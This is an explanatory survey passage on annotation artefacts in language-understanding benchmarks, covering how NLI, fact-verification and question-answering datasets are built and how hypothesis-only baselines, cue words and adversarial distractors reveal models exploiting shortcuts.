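# Dataset artefacts in language-understanding benchmarks, and what converted datasets measure

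## How labelled language benchmarks are made and used

Researchers train and test language-processing systems largely on labelled datasets. Each item is a short text, or a pair of texts, with an answer that someone has recorded as correct. A research group trains a model on one part of the dataset, tests it on another, and treats the share of correct answers as a measure of some skill, such as drawing inferences or recognising that two sentences mean the same thing. A dataset becomes a benchmark when many groups use it to compare their models.

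People who write benchmark items by the thousand fall into habits, which can create a link between an item's wording and its answer that has nothing to do with the skill being tested. Researchers call this an annotation artefact. A different problem can arise when someone rewrites the items in a finished dataset for a new purpose and renames the answers, because the old answers may not fit their new names.

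### Inference, question answering and paraphrase

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is false, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. In one SNLI example, the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing", the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport", and the label is "entailment".

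Labelling a pair of sentences as contradictory or neutral requires a convention about whether they describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same sinking; otherwise the pair is neutral. But if every pair is assumed to describe one event, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch. Bowman and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in SNLI by having both sentences describe a single photograph, so "contradiction" in SNLI means roughly that the two sentences cannot describe the same scene.

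Question answering comes in several formats. In the extractive format, the answer is a stretch of the passage itself. For example, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) pairs the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" with a paragraph on meteorology, and the answer is "gravity". *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses yes/no questions. "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?" goes with a passage on the Great Storm of 1987, and the answer is yes. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) uses multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils. One question, on a story about the invention of the stamp, is where the first postage stamp was made, and the correct option of the four is "in England".

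Paraphrase detection is the task of deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives the example "Flights from New York to Florida". "Flights to Florida from NYC" is a paraphrase of it, but "Flights from Florida to New York" is not, even though it uses the same words.

### Elicited, judged and converted items

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) sorted ten NLI datasets by how they were made, and the division is useful for the other tasks too. For an elicited item, a worker is given a label and writes a text to fit it. For a judged item, a worker is given an existing pair of texts and chooses the label. For a converted item (also called "recast"), a program rewrites an item from another task and derives the new label from the old answer.

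SNLI is the standard example of elicitation. Workers on a crowdsourcing site saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions, called hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". About 2,500 workers produced 570,000 pairs. The procedure guarantees equal numbers of each label. It also means that workers wrote every hypothesis to fit a given label, and they tended to keep it as short as the task allowed, at around seven words.

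A dataset can have far fewer writers than examples. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found that 380 workers produced 402,517 examples in MultiNLI (MNLI), a successor to SNLI with premises from fiction, telephone speech, government reports and other genres. In OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science dataset, one person wrote 24 percent of the examples.

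For BoolQ, annotators judged existing questions rather than writing new ones. The questions are Google queries from people who did not know the answer and had not been asked to write a question. An annotator looked for a Wikipedia passage that settled the query and marked the answer yes or no. Clark and colleagues chose this method because workers who must invent statements tend to produce ones that need only surface reading, whereas recognising a subtle inference is easier than thinking one up. The makers of such a dataset still influence it, because someone decides which pairs the annotators judge. For BoolQ, a program kept only queries that began with a word such as "did" or "is" and returned a Wikipedia page in the first five results.

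Conversion works because the tasks are closely related. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in their survey *Beyond Leaderboards*, even count question answering as a kind of inference, reasoning that the passage and question together entail the answer. One of the converted datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined was originally a test of what pronouns refer to. The sentence "People raise dogs because they are obedient" became a premise, and a program made hypotheses by replacing "they" with "dogs" or "people". The hypothesis is entailed only if it uses the correct noun, here "dogs".

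Two more converted sets belong to GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from nine existing datasets. To make QNLI, they paired each SQuAD question with each sentence of its paragraph, dropped pairs with little word overlap, and asked whether the sentence contains the answer. They classed QNLI as an inference task, although a question can't be true or false. They derived WNLI from a pronoun test and warned that a model's score on the converted items has no systematic relation to its score on the original task. Training ALIGN, a model that judges whether one text supports another, also involved converting many datasets.

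Many datasets mix these methods. A program generated most candidate pairs for PAWS by swapping words, and people then judged them. In SciTail, one of the ten NLI sets, the hypotheses are converted exam answers, and crowdworkers supplied the labels.

### Gold labels and majority baselines

The gold label is the answer that a dataset records as correct for an item. Gold labels vary widely in how thoroughly they have been checked. For about a tenth of SNLI, Bowman and colleagues asked four more workers to label each pair, and the gold label is the one chosen by at least three of the five people, including the writer. About 58 percent of these pairs had a unanimous label, and 2 percent had no majority. In almost 7 percent, the majority overruled the writer. The whole test set was checked this way, but most of the training set was not, and there the gold label is the one the writer was aiming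 for.

Zhang and colleagues applied a strict agreement rule to PAWS, keeping only pairs on which at least four of five raters agreed. Such a rule gives cleaner labels but removes items on which competent readers differ. In BoolQ, a single annotator decided each answer. When three of the dataset's creators relabelled 110 questions together, their answers matched the original ones 90 percent of the time, and about half of the mismatches were ambiguous or debatable.

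Scores also need a baseline for comparison. The usual minimum is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common label. On SNLI this is about 34 percent. On BoolQ it is 62 percent, because most answers are yes, so the 69.6 percent that Clark and colleagues reached with BoolQ's own training data was a poor result. On one small NLI dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested, the baseline was 85 percent. When labels are this uneven, researchers often also report F1, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it found.

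### Why a random split keeps the regularities

Researchers divide a dataset, commonly at random, into training data, development data for choosing settings, and test data. Rajpurkar and colleagues split SQuAD's Wikipedia articles randomly, with 80 percent for training and 10 percent each for development and test. SNLI comes with a fixed split in which no photo caption appears in more than one part. Splitting by article or caption keeps the same source text from appearing in both training and test data, but patterns that run through the whole dataset still appear in both.

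Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, explains why a test set drawn from the same data as the training set can reward a model for learning artefacts. A worker who needs a false caption can simply insert "not" into the true one, and has much less reason to use the word when writing an entailed caption. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 hypotheses in a dataset contain "not" and that 800 of them are labelled "contradiction". A random tenth of the data will then contain about 100 such hypotheses, about 80 of them contradictions. A model that has learned from the training data that "not" means contradiction will be right on roughly four in five of these test items. But the rule is not a valid inference, since "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping". Test accuracy cannot reveal that the model relies on the rule, because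 the rule works about as well on the test data as on the training data.

Geva and colleagues measured part of this effect by training BERT, a widely used pretrained model, on some workers' items and testing it on other workers' items. Compared with a random split of the same size, accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by 12 to 23 points for each of five groups of unseen workers. On MNLI the change ranged from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of 2.5. The unseen workers might have written harder questions, so the researchers also took the most productive workers and moved a small part of one worker's items into the training data. Accuracy then rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and on CommonsenseQA, a third dataset, which difficulty cannot explain, but it barely changed on MNLI.

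Personal style therefore seems to matter little in MNLI. But splitting the data by worker can only reveal habits that differ between workers. If most workers use "not" when they need to write a contradiction, that habit will appear on both sides of the split.

Evidence from other tasks supports this. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, compared random splits with newly gathered samples of similar text on seven language tasks. In one task, a classifier built on BERT had to detect whether two words in a sentence had been swapped. It made about 80 percent fewer errors than random guessing under a random split, and 45 percent fewer on new text. None of the seven tasks was inference, question answering or paraphrase, and changes in language over time account for some of the gap, so the figures do not apply directly to those three tasks.

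### Fine-tuning and prompting

Modern language models are first pretrained, which means they learn to predict words in a very large body of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes two ways to use a labelled dataset with a pretrained model. Fine-tuning continues the training on the dataset's own examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, and changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Prompting gives the model an instruction in ordinary language, sometimes followed by solved examples, and then the item, without changing the weights. It is called zero-shot prompting when there are no solved examples and few-shot when there are several.

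Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, used both prompting and fine-tuning. Their NLI prompt ended with "Answer with one word: entailment, neutral, or contradiction", and for models with open weights they took the answer word with the highest probability. On MNLI, the prompted model Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9 percent, against 87.8 percent for RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019 that they had fine-tuned on MNLI's training data. Muse Glimmer 30B, a prompted model similar in size to Qwen, scored only 67.2 percent, largely because it favoured one answer regardless of the item. A low score under prompting can thus reflect a bias towards a particular word as well as a lack of skill.

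Fine-tuning trains a model on hundreds of thousands of examples, from which it can learn a dataset's quirks. For this reason, Linzen thought it arguably unfair to compare fine-tuned models with human annotators who had never seen the data. Brown and colleagues expected prompting to reduce this risk, except for correlations that are common across the pretraining text. They also had to deal with contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, because text collected from the web may include the benchmarks.

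### Teaching material and measuring instrument

GLUE did much to bring these datasets into wide use. Seven of its nine tasks use pairs of texts, and their training sets range from 634 examples in WNLI to 393,000 in MNLI. Its website scores submissions, partly against test labels that have never been public, and ranks them on a leaderboard by their average score across tasks.

Researchers still use the older datasets despite the rise of large language models. Developers of encoders, compact models that turn text into numerical representations for tasks such as classification and search, routinely report GLUE scores, as in *Seq vs Seq* (2025) and *UltraBERT* (2026). *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) uses MNLI and Quora question pairs to compare pretraining methods, and *ConMeZO* (2025) uses SNLI, MNLI and another inference set to test a fine-tuning method.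 *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), a study of social reasoning in language models, uses 670 SNLI items to check general linguistic performance.

Researchers often use the same dataset to train models and to evaluate them. The best early result on BoolQ, 80.4 percent, came from training BERT first on MNLI and then on BoolQ. In experiments with inference data, Clark and colleagues used the model's probability for "entailment" as its probability of answering "yes". *ModernELECTRA* (2026) also starts its runs on three smaller GLUE tasks from a model tuned on MNLI, and it reports MNLI accuracy as one of its results.

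When the same benchmark supplies both training and test data, a model can learn patterns specific to that dataset as well as the task. If a model learns from MNLI that "not" signals contradiction, following that rule will improve its score on MNLI's test data, and it may apply the rule to other datasets too. Linzen therefore recommended training models on data separate from the benchmark used to evaluate them, with no fine-tuning on the benchmark itself.

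Later users may also misread what a label means. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, argue that a test score is only inductive evidence of understanding and that its interpretation needs its own justification, a requirement known in psychology as construct validity. For GLUE's RTE task, for example, Wang and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, "not entailment". This is harmless when testing only whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. But a user who reads the merged label as "false" will count as false every hypothesis that the premise neither entails nor contradicts.

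## Annotation artefacts in natural language inference data

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used the term "annotation artefact" for patterns that arise because the framing of a writing task influences what crowdworkers write. An item can contain an artefact and still be correctly labelled. For example, "There are animals outdoors" follows from "Two dogs are running through a field". But so many entailed hypotheses take this form, and so few others do, that the form alone predicts the label.

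### From instructions to habits

Gururangan and colleagues noticed that each of the three sample answers in SNLI's instructions uses a device that recurs throughout the dataset. "There are animals outdoors" replaces "dogs" with a broader word, drops the number and generalises the field to "outdoors". "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" adds a purpose not mentioned in the caption. "The pets are sitting on a couch" describes the dogs doing something they cannot do while running.

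Another SNLI caption is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The entailed hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", leaves out the people's sex and makes the number approximate. The neutral hypothesis, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", adds a motive. The contradiction, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", uses negation.

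These habits save workers effort. A vaguer version of a caption is almost certain to be true, and a caption rarely confirms or rules out a motive. Poliak and colleagues found that workers often contradicted a caption by writing that the person in it was sleeping, which works for nearly any photo of somebody doing something. The word "cat" also signals contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Bowman and colleagues warned SNLI's workers against reusing the same sentence for many captions, but a worker could follow that rule and still use the same method to write every sentence.

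Gururangan and colleagues thought the sample answers had probably primed the workers. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, tested this idea on 14 other datasets, mostly for question answering. On average, 73 percent of the sample questions in a dataset's instructions shared one word pattern, and about 60 percent of the collected items had the same pattern. They also ran an experiment in which ten participants wrote questions about how long events last. "How long" appeared in 68 percent of the questions when the instructions included samples and in 38 percent when they did not.

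Samples therefore seem to strengthen habits that people would partly have anyway. SNLI's vocabulary fits this account. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) lists the words that most strongly indicate a contradiction in a third of SNLI's training data. "Couch", which comes from the sample answer, is fourth. The top three, "sleeping", "Nobody" and "asleep", do not appear in the samples.

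### Predicting the label without the premise

Entailment is a relation between two texts, so one text alone should reveal little about the label. To test this, researchers train a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that receives the hypotheses and labels but never the premises. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. It labelled 67.0 percent of SNLI's test items correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3 percent. On MNLI it reached 53.9 percent for genres in the training data and 52.3 percent for new genres, against a majority baseline of about 35 percent.

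Hypothesis-only accuracy depends on the classifier. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, and got 61.6 percent on SNLI from hypotheses alone and 89.4 percent from premises and hypotheses together. Proebsting and Poliak got 72 percent from hypotheses alone with BERT. Each hypothesis-only result is a lower limit on how well labels can be predicted from hypotheses, since a better classifier might score higher.

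Román Jaimes, like Poliak and colleagues before him, proposed treating the hypothesis-only score as the real baseline for SNLI. This is a sensible standard for claiming progress. But he also inferred that a model scoring between 33 and 62 percent is probably relying on spurious correlations, which does not follow. A model could reach 60 percent by comparing the premise and hypothesis badly, and accuracy alone would not distinguish it from one that ignored the premise.

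### Which words and lengths give the label away

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

A PMI of zero means no association. The fraction equals the label's share among items with the word, divided by its share among all items. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, counted words in 8,500 MNLI pairs. "No" occurred 461 times in the hypotheses, 407 of them in contradictions, a share of 0.88. Contradictions make up about a third of all items, so the fraction is about 2.65 and its natural logarithm is 0.97. The published figure is 0.93 because it uses smoothed counts.

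Gururangan and colleagues smoothed the counts by adding 100 to each, which stops rare words from dominating the list. Only words that are both frequent and unevenly spread across the labels keep a high score. Suppose a word occurs five times, always in contradictions. Its raw PMI is 1.10, the highest possible value with three equally common labels, though five occurrences are weak evidence. Smoothing changes the word's counts for the three labels from 5, 0 and 0 to 105, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to about 0.03.

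In SNLI, the top words for entailment include "outdoors", "instrument" and "animal". Neutral hypotheses are associated with modifiers and superlatives, such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite", which add a detail that the premise leaves open. "Nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" are associated with contradiction. MNLI has no photo captions, and its top words are more abstract. They include "some" and "various" for entailment, "because" and "popular" for neutral, and "never" and "nothing" for contradiction.

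The classifier's 67 percent accuracy comes from many cues together, and no single word or phrase accounts for much of it. Román Jaimes found "nobody is" 1,784 times in SNLI's training data, always in a contradiction, but the phrase helps with only about one in a hundred of the roughly 183,000 contradictions there.

Hypothesis length is another cue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60 percent of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Workers may have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8 percent of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the other pairs.

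### Easy and hard test items

Gururangan and colleagues then used their classifier to divide each test set. They called an item "easy" if the classifier had labelled it correctly without the premise, and "hard" if it had not. They trained three leading systems of the time on the full training data and scored them on both parts. The best, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), got 93.4 percent of SNLI's easy items right and 72.7 percent of the hard ones. Its headline accuracy of 86.5 percent is an average of these two figures, weighted by the size of each part. The easy part is 67 percent of the test set, because that was the classifier's accuracy:

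0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 = 62.6 + 24.0 = 86.6

The small difference from 86.5 is due to rounding. DIIN's error rate was about four times as high on the hard items as on the easy ones, so the hard third of the test set accounted for two thirds of DIIN's mistakes. On MNLI's familiar genres, it scored 87.6 percent on easy items and 64.1 percent on hard ones.

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such systems rely heavily on artefacts. The gap fits that conclusion but does not establish it, because the hard items may be hard for other reasons. The simple classifier is likely to misclassify a subtle, odd or mislabelled hypothesis, which would also be harder for any other system to classify correctly. DIIN must also have used the premise to some extent, since a system that only repeated the classifier's answers would get every hard item wrong.

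An item can be "easy" without containing an artefact, because a classifier that guesses among three labels is right a third of the time. If fastText had recognised the label in half the items and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 67 percent.

These scores are dated because DIIN is older than BERT and today's language models. Whether the data contain the cues and how much newer models still use them are separate questions.

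### Ten datasets compared

Gururangan and colleagues studied two elicited datasets. Poliak and colleagues ran the hypothesis-only test on ten datasets, including judged and converted ones. They adapted InferSent, a neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained it on each dataset's hypotheses. The table gives the model's accuracy on the test data, or on the development data for MNLI.

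| Dataset | How made | Approximate pairs | Hypothesis only (%) | Majority baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MNLI | elicited | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
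| SPR | converted | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | converted | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | converted | 3,400 | 49.9 | 49.9 |

The model beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. Its lead over the baseline was by far the largest on SNLI, but it was about the same on SPR, a converted dataset, as on MNLI. Poliak and colleagues therefore saw no clear trend by how the datasets were made.

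The causes also differ. The task in SPR is to decide whether a participant in an event has some property, such as being sentient. The model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", using general knowledge about experts and campaigns. Poliak and colleagues treated this as a different kind of bias because the regularity holds in the world, not just in the dataset.

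In FN+, the cue is bad grammar. A program made the FN+ hypotheses by replacing one word in a sentence, and poor replacements often produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 hypotheses by hand. Of those that the model had correctly labelled as entailed, 88 percent were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

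The four datasets on which the model failed to beat the baseline are the four smallest, with 10,000 pairs or fewer, so it may have had too little data to learn from. SICK supports this explanation, since Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and word overlap strongly predicted its labels. In DPR, the converted pronoun test, the hypotheses repeat the whole premise, so the model had nearly everything it needed and still did no better than chance. A hypothesis-only model can therefore fail either because the data is clean or because the model is weak.

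A controlled comparison by Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues gives better evidence about production methods, because it used one pool of 19 professional annotators and collected 8,500 pairs with each method. When annotators wrote hypotheses from scratch, as for MNLI, a hypothesis-only model based on RoBERTa scored 57.9 percent. The score was 48.3 percent when the premise was a full paragraph, and 40.4 percent when annotators edited three copies of the premise, one for each label. Editing keeps the three hypotheses similar, and it largely removed the link between negation and contradiction. When the model was given both premise and hypothesis, accuracy fell only from 84.8 to 82.9 percent, so noisier labels cannot explain the drop in the hypothesis-only score.

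But the edited data were less useful for training. Models trained first on the edited data and then on eight other language tasks averaged 69.6 points, compared with 72.2 for data written from scratch and 67.3 for no inference training. The researchers suggested that editing might suit test data better than training data.

Expert writers may also leave fewer cues. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, hypothesis-only accuracy was about 60 percent on items by lay writers and up to 14 points lower on items by experts. However, the classifier was trained only on items by lay writers, so it could not learn the experts' own habits.

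The hypothesis-only test of *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, has a similar limit. Two prompted language models given only the hypotheses got F1 scores of 21 to 29 percent, below the 33 percent expected from guessing. This is evidence against obvious cues such as "not" in contradictions. A classifier trained on the dataset's examples would be a stricter test, because it could also learn cues that nobody anticipated.

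### Hypotheses written by language models

Replacing crowdworkers with language models does not remove the problem. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B a slightly changed version of SNLI's original instructions. Each model wrote new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions, which produced about 134,000 pairs. The researchers then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, and it reached 72 percent accuracy on the human-written ones. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports 86 percent for Mistral, 91 for Llama-2 and 96 for GPT-4.

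The researchers checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94 percent of GPT-4's labels and 93 percent of SNLI's, but GPT-4's hypotheses were more repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. A simple classifier using only ten words as features scored above 60 percent accuracy on each model's hypotheses but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

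The models' hypotheses had patterns similar to the workers'. GPT-4 also used "outdoors" and "person" in entailed hypotheses, mentioned friends and enjoyment in neutral ones, and described people as sleeping in contradictory ones. BERT trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 88 percent on GPT-4's, higher than on SNLI's own. Several of the words that give away the label come from the sample answers, including "There" for GPT-4, "catch" for Llama-2 and "couch" for Mistral. The three models date from 2023 and their output was unfiltered, so the percentages may not hold for newer models or carefully curated data.

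Having people revise a model's text reduces artefacts somewhat. A hypothesis-only model scored 41.6 percent accuracy on *WANLI*, a dataset of GPT-3 text revised by workers, against 49.6 percent on a subset of MNLI of the same size. But *WANLI* (2022) also reports new links between words and labels, which may reflect patterns in GPT-3's writing.

### Claims and evidence in fact verification

Fact verification has the same structure as natural language inference, with the claim as the hypothesis and the evidence as the premise. The labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The best-known dataset, *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), has 185,445 claims that annotators made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. To negate a claim, annotators generally just added "not", according to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020).

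FEVER shows a similar result to SNLI. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER's claims without the evidence. It reached 61.7 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 33.3 percent. They also ranked word pairs by local mutual information, which multiplies PMI by how often the pair and the label occur together and so favours common phrases. "Did not" ranked first for refuted claims, and 83 percent of its occurrences in the training data were in claims with that label.

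General knowledge could also help a model judge a claim without evidence. Schuster and colleagues tested this by training InferSent with pretrained word representations, which carry some knowledge of the world, and again with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 57.3 to 54.1 percent with the random ones, so most of the advantage seems to come from the wording of the claims.

*FaVIQ* (2021) builds its claims from questions that people asked because they wanted an answer, instead of having people write claims to order. In samples of 30 refuted claims each from FEVER and *FaVIQ*, negation accounted for 30 percent of the FEVER claims and none of the *FaVIQ* claims.

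Schuster and colleagues also built a test set in which the claim alone does not predict the label. For the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and its supporting evidence, for example, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence in which he is American. Each claim is supported by one piece of evidence and refuted by the other, so a model that ignores the evidence scores 50 percent. BERT trained on FEVER with evidence scored 86.2 percent on the ordinary supported and refuted items and 58.3 percent on the new ones.

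The evidence can contain artefacts too. FEVER's annotators recorded evidence for supported and refuted claims, but had none to record for claims they labelled "not enough information". Anyone who trains a model on that label must therefore decide what to supply as evidence. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) compared several choices using SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. The crudest was a fixed statement that there is no evidence, another was a random, unrelated passage, and the most demanding were passages on the right topic that do not settle the claim.

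Models trained with the placeholder got a perfect F1 score for "not enough information" when the test items also used the placeholder. On related but insufficient passages, they scored zero in all 15 runs with three pretrained models, because they had learned to recognise the placeholder. On 54 such passages that human annotators had confirmed as insufficient, a placeholder-trained model never predicted the right label and gave it an average probability of about 1 percent. Training with random passages did little better, at 22 percent correct.

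Fine-tuning can even remove an ability a model already has. Qiu and colleagues first tested the language model Qwen2.5-7B by prompting alone, and it recognised 96 percent of the 54 insufficient passages, partly because it chose "not enough information" too often overall. After fine-tuning with the placeholder, it recognised 1 percent.

The placeholder is a deliberately extreme case, and 54 passages from one scientific dataset are a small sample. However, Qiu and colleagues found the same collapse in smaller tests on FEVER and on HoVer, a dataset whose claims require several pieces of evidence. Training one of the smaller models on a balanced mixture of all the constructions raised its success on the 54 passages to 92 percent, but its scores still varied with the kind of passage. The researchers therefore recommend that benchmarks record how each "not enough information" item was made and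 report results for each kind separately.

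## Question answering without the question or the passage

A question-answering item has a question and an answer, and may also have a passage or a list of options. Researchers can look for artefacts by withholding one of these parts and measuring how much of a model's accuracy remains, just as a hypothesis-only baseline withholds the premise.

### Removing part of a reading test

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained existing models on versions of five reading datasets with the question or the passage removed. To remove the question, they paired each passage with a randomly chosen question. To remove the passage, they replaced it with random text, which still included the candidate answers if the model had to pick one from the passage.

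Each item in the Children's Book Test gives a passage of 20 sentences from a children's book, then the next sentence with a word missing, and the model picks the word from ten candidates. When the missing word was a verb, one model scored 52.5 percent with the passage and 55.7 percent without it. Prepositions gave a similar result, probably because the words around the gap already show which verb or preposition fits. Missing names depend more on the passage. A stronger model scored 74.9 percent on them with the passage and 50.6 percent without it.

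In Who-did-What, the model fills in a person's name in a sentence from one news article by reading another article about the same event. Without the sentence, which serves as the question, a model still scored 52.2 percent, against 67.0 percent with it. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the model had memorised facts about particular people. On CNN, a similar dataset that replaces names with placeholders to prevent this, accuracy fell from 77.8 to 38.3 percent without the question.

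SQuAD did best, in that removing either the question or the passage greatly lowered the model's score. The F1 score, which measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the recorded answer, was 79.1 with both parts, 14.8 without the question and 4.0 without the passage. The last figure is low partly because SQuAD requires the model to extract its answer from the passage.

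Multiple-choice reading tests are more exposed, and current models still answer many of their questions correctly without the passage. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, found that models lost an average of 43 percent of their accuracy on RACE when given only the questions and options. At that rate, a model that scores 90 percent with the passage would score about 51 percent without it, about twice what guessing would give. Some of that accuracy must come from general knowledge rather than artefacts.

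### Sentences that resemble the question

SQuAD's good result shows that a model needs both the question and the passage, but the model may still use them superficially. In a typical item, one sentence of the passage shares several words with the question. A model can find that sentence and return a phrase of the right type, such as a person's name for a "who" question. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) cites earlier work in which more than 90 percent of SQuAD questions could be answered from a single sentence.

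*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested for this shortcut by adding a second sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. A program first changed some of the question's words, turning "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into a question about NBC and foreign distribution. It then chose a false answer of roughly the right type and combined it with the altered question to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer.

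In another item, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the passage is John Elway. When Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, a leading model's answer changed to Jeff Dean.

When Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage, the average F1 score across sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This is a worst-case figure, because for each item they used whichever of up to five candidate sentences lowered the model's score most. With one sentence chosen at random, a leading model's score fell from 80.0 to 46.9, while the human score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

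The errors fit the proposed shortcut. When the four models studied most closely gave a wrong answer, it came from the added sentence 96.6 percent of the time. The models also did better on short questions. Changing one word of a short question makes it much less similar to the added sentence, whereas a long question still shares many words with it.

Training on such items helped less than it first seemed to. One model's score on the altered passages rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after Jia and Liang retrained it on passages with similar added sentences. When they moved the added sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning and used different false answers, the score dropped to 39.2. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few familiar names.

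These models all predate BERT, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the results show that ordinary SQuAD passages cannot be used to distinguish careful reading from word matching, because they seldom contain a misleading sentence of this kind.

### Answering two-step questions in one step

HotpotQA was an attempt to make reading tests harder. Crowdworkers wrote questions that were supposed to require multi-hop reasoning, which here means combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Each item includes those two paragraphs and eight others as distractors.

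Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, give the example of a question that asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a nature reserve protects. One paragraph identifies the animal as the bonobo, and another gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without reading about the reserve.

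To see how often this works, the researchers built a version of BERT that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine facts across paragraphs. It scored 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best system of the time. They also gave graduate students 200 questions of the bonobo type, in which one paragraph leads to the other. Students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4, and others who saw all of them except the first of the two needed paragraphs scored 82.1.

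Min and colleagues then examined 100 of these questions by hand. Only 27 required both paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak, usually because only one paragraph mentioned the type of thing the question asked for. Another 26 contained more information than a reader needed to answer them. One described a company's founder at length, although the company had only one founder. But the model did little better than chance on comparison questions that clearly needed both paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first.

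Better distractors are hard to find. When the researchers replaced the original ones with paragraphs that their model wrongly rated as likely to contain the answer, its score fell to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after they retrained the model on the new kind of distractor.

### Why choosing is easier than answering

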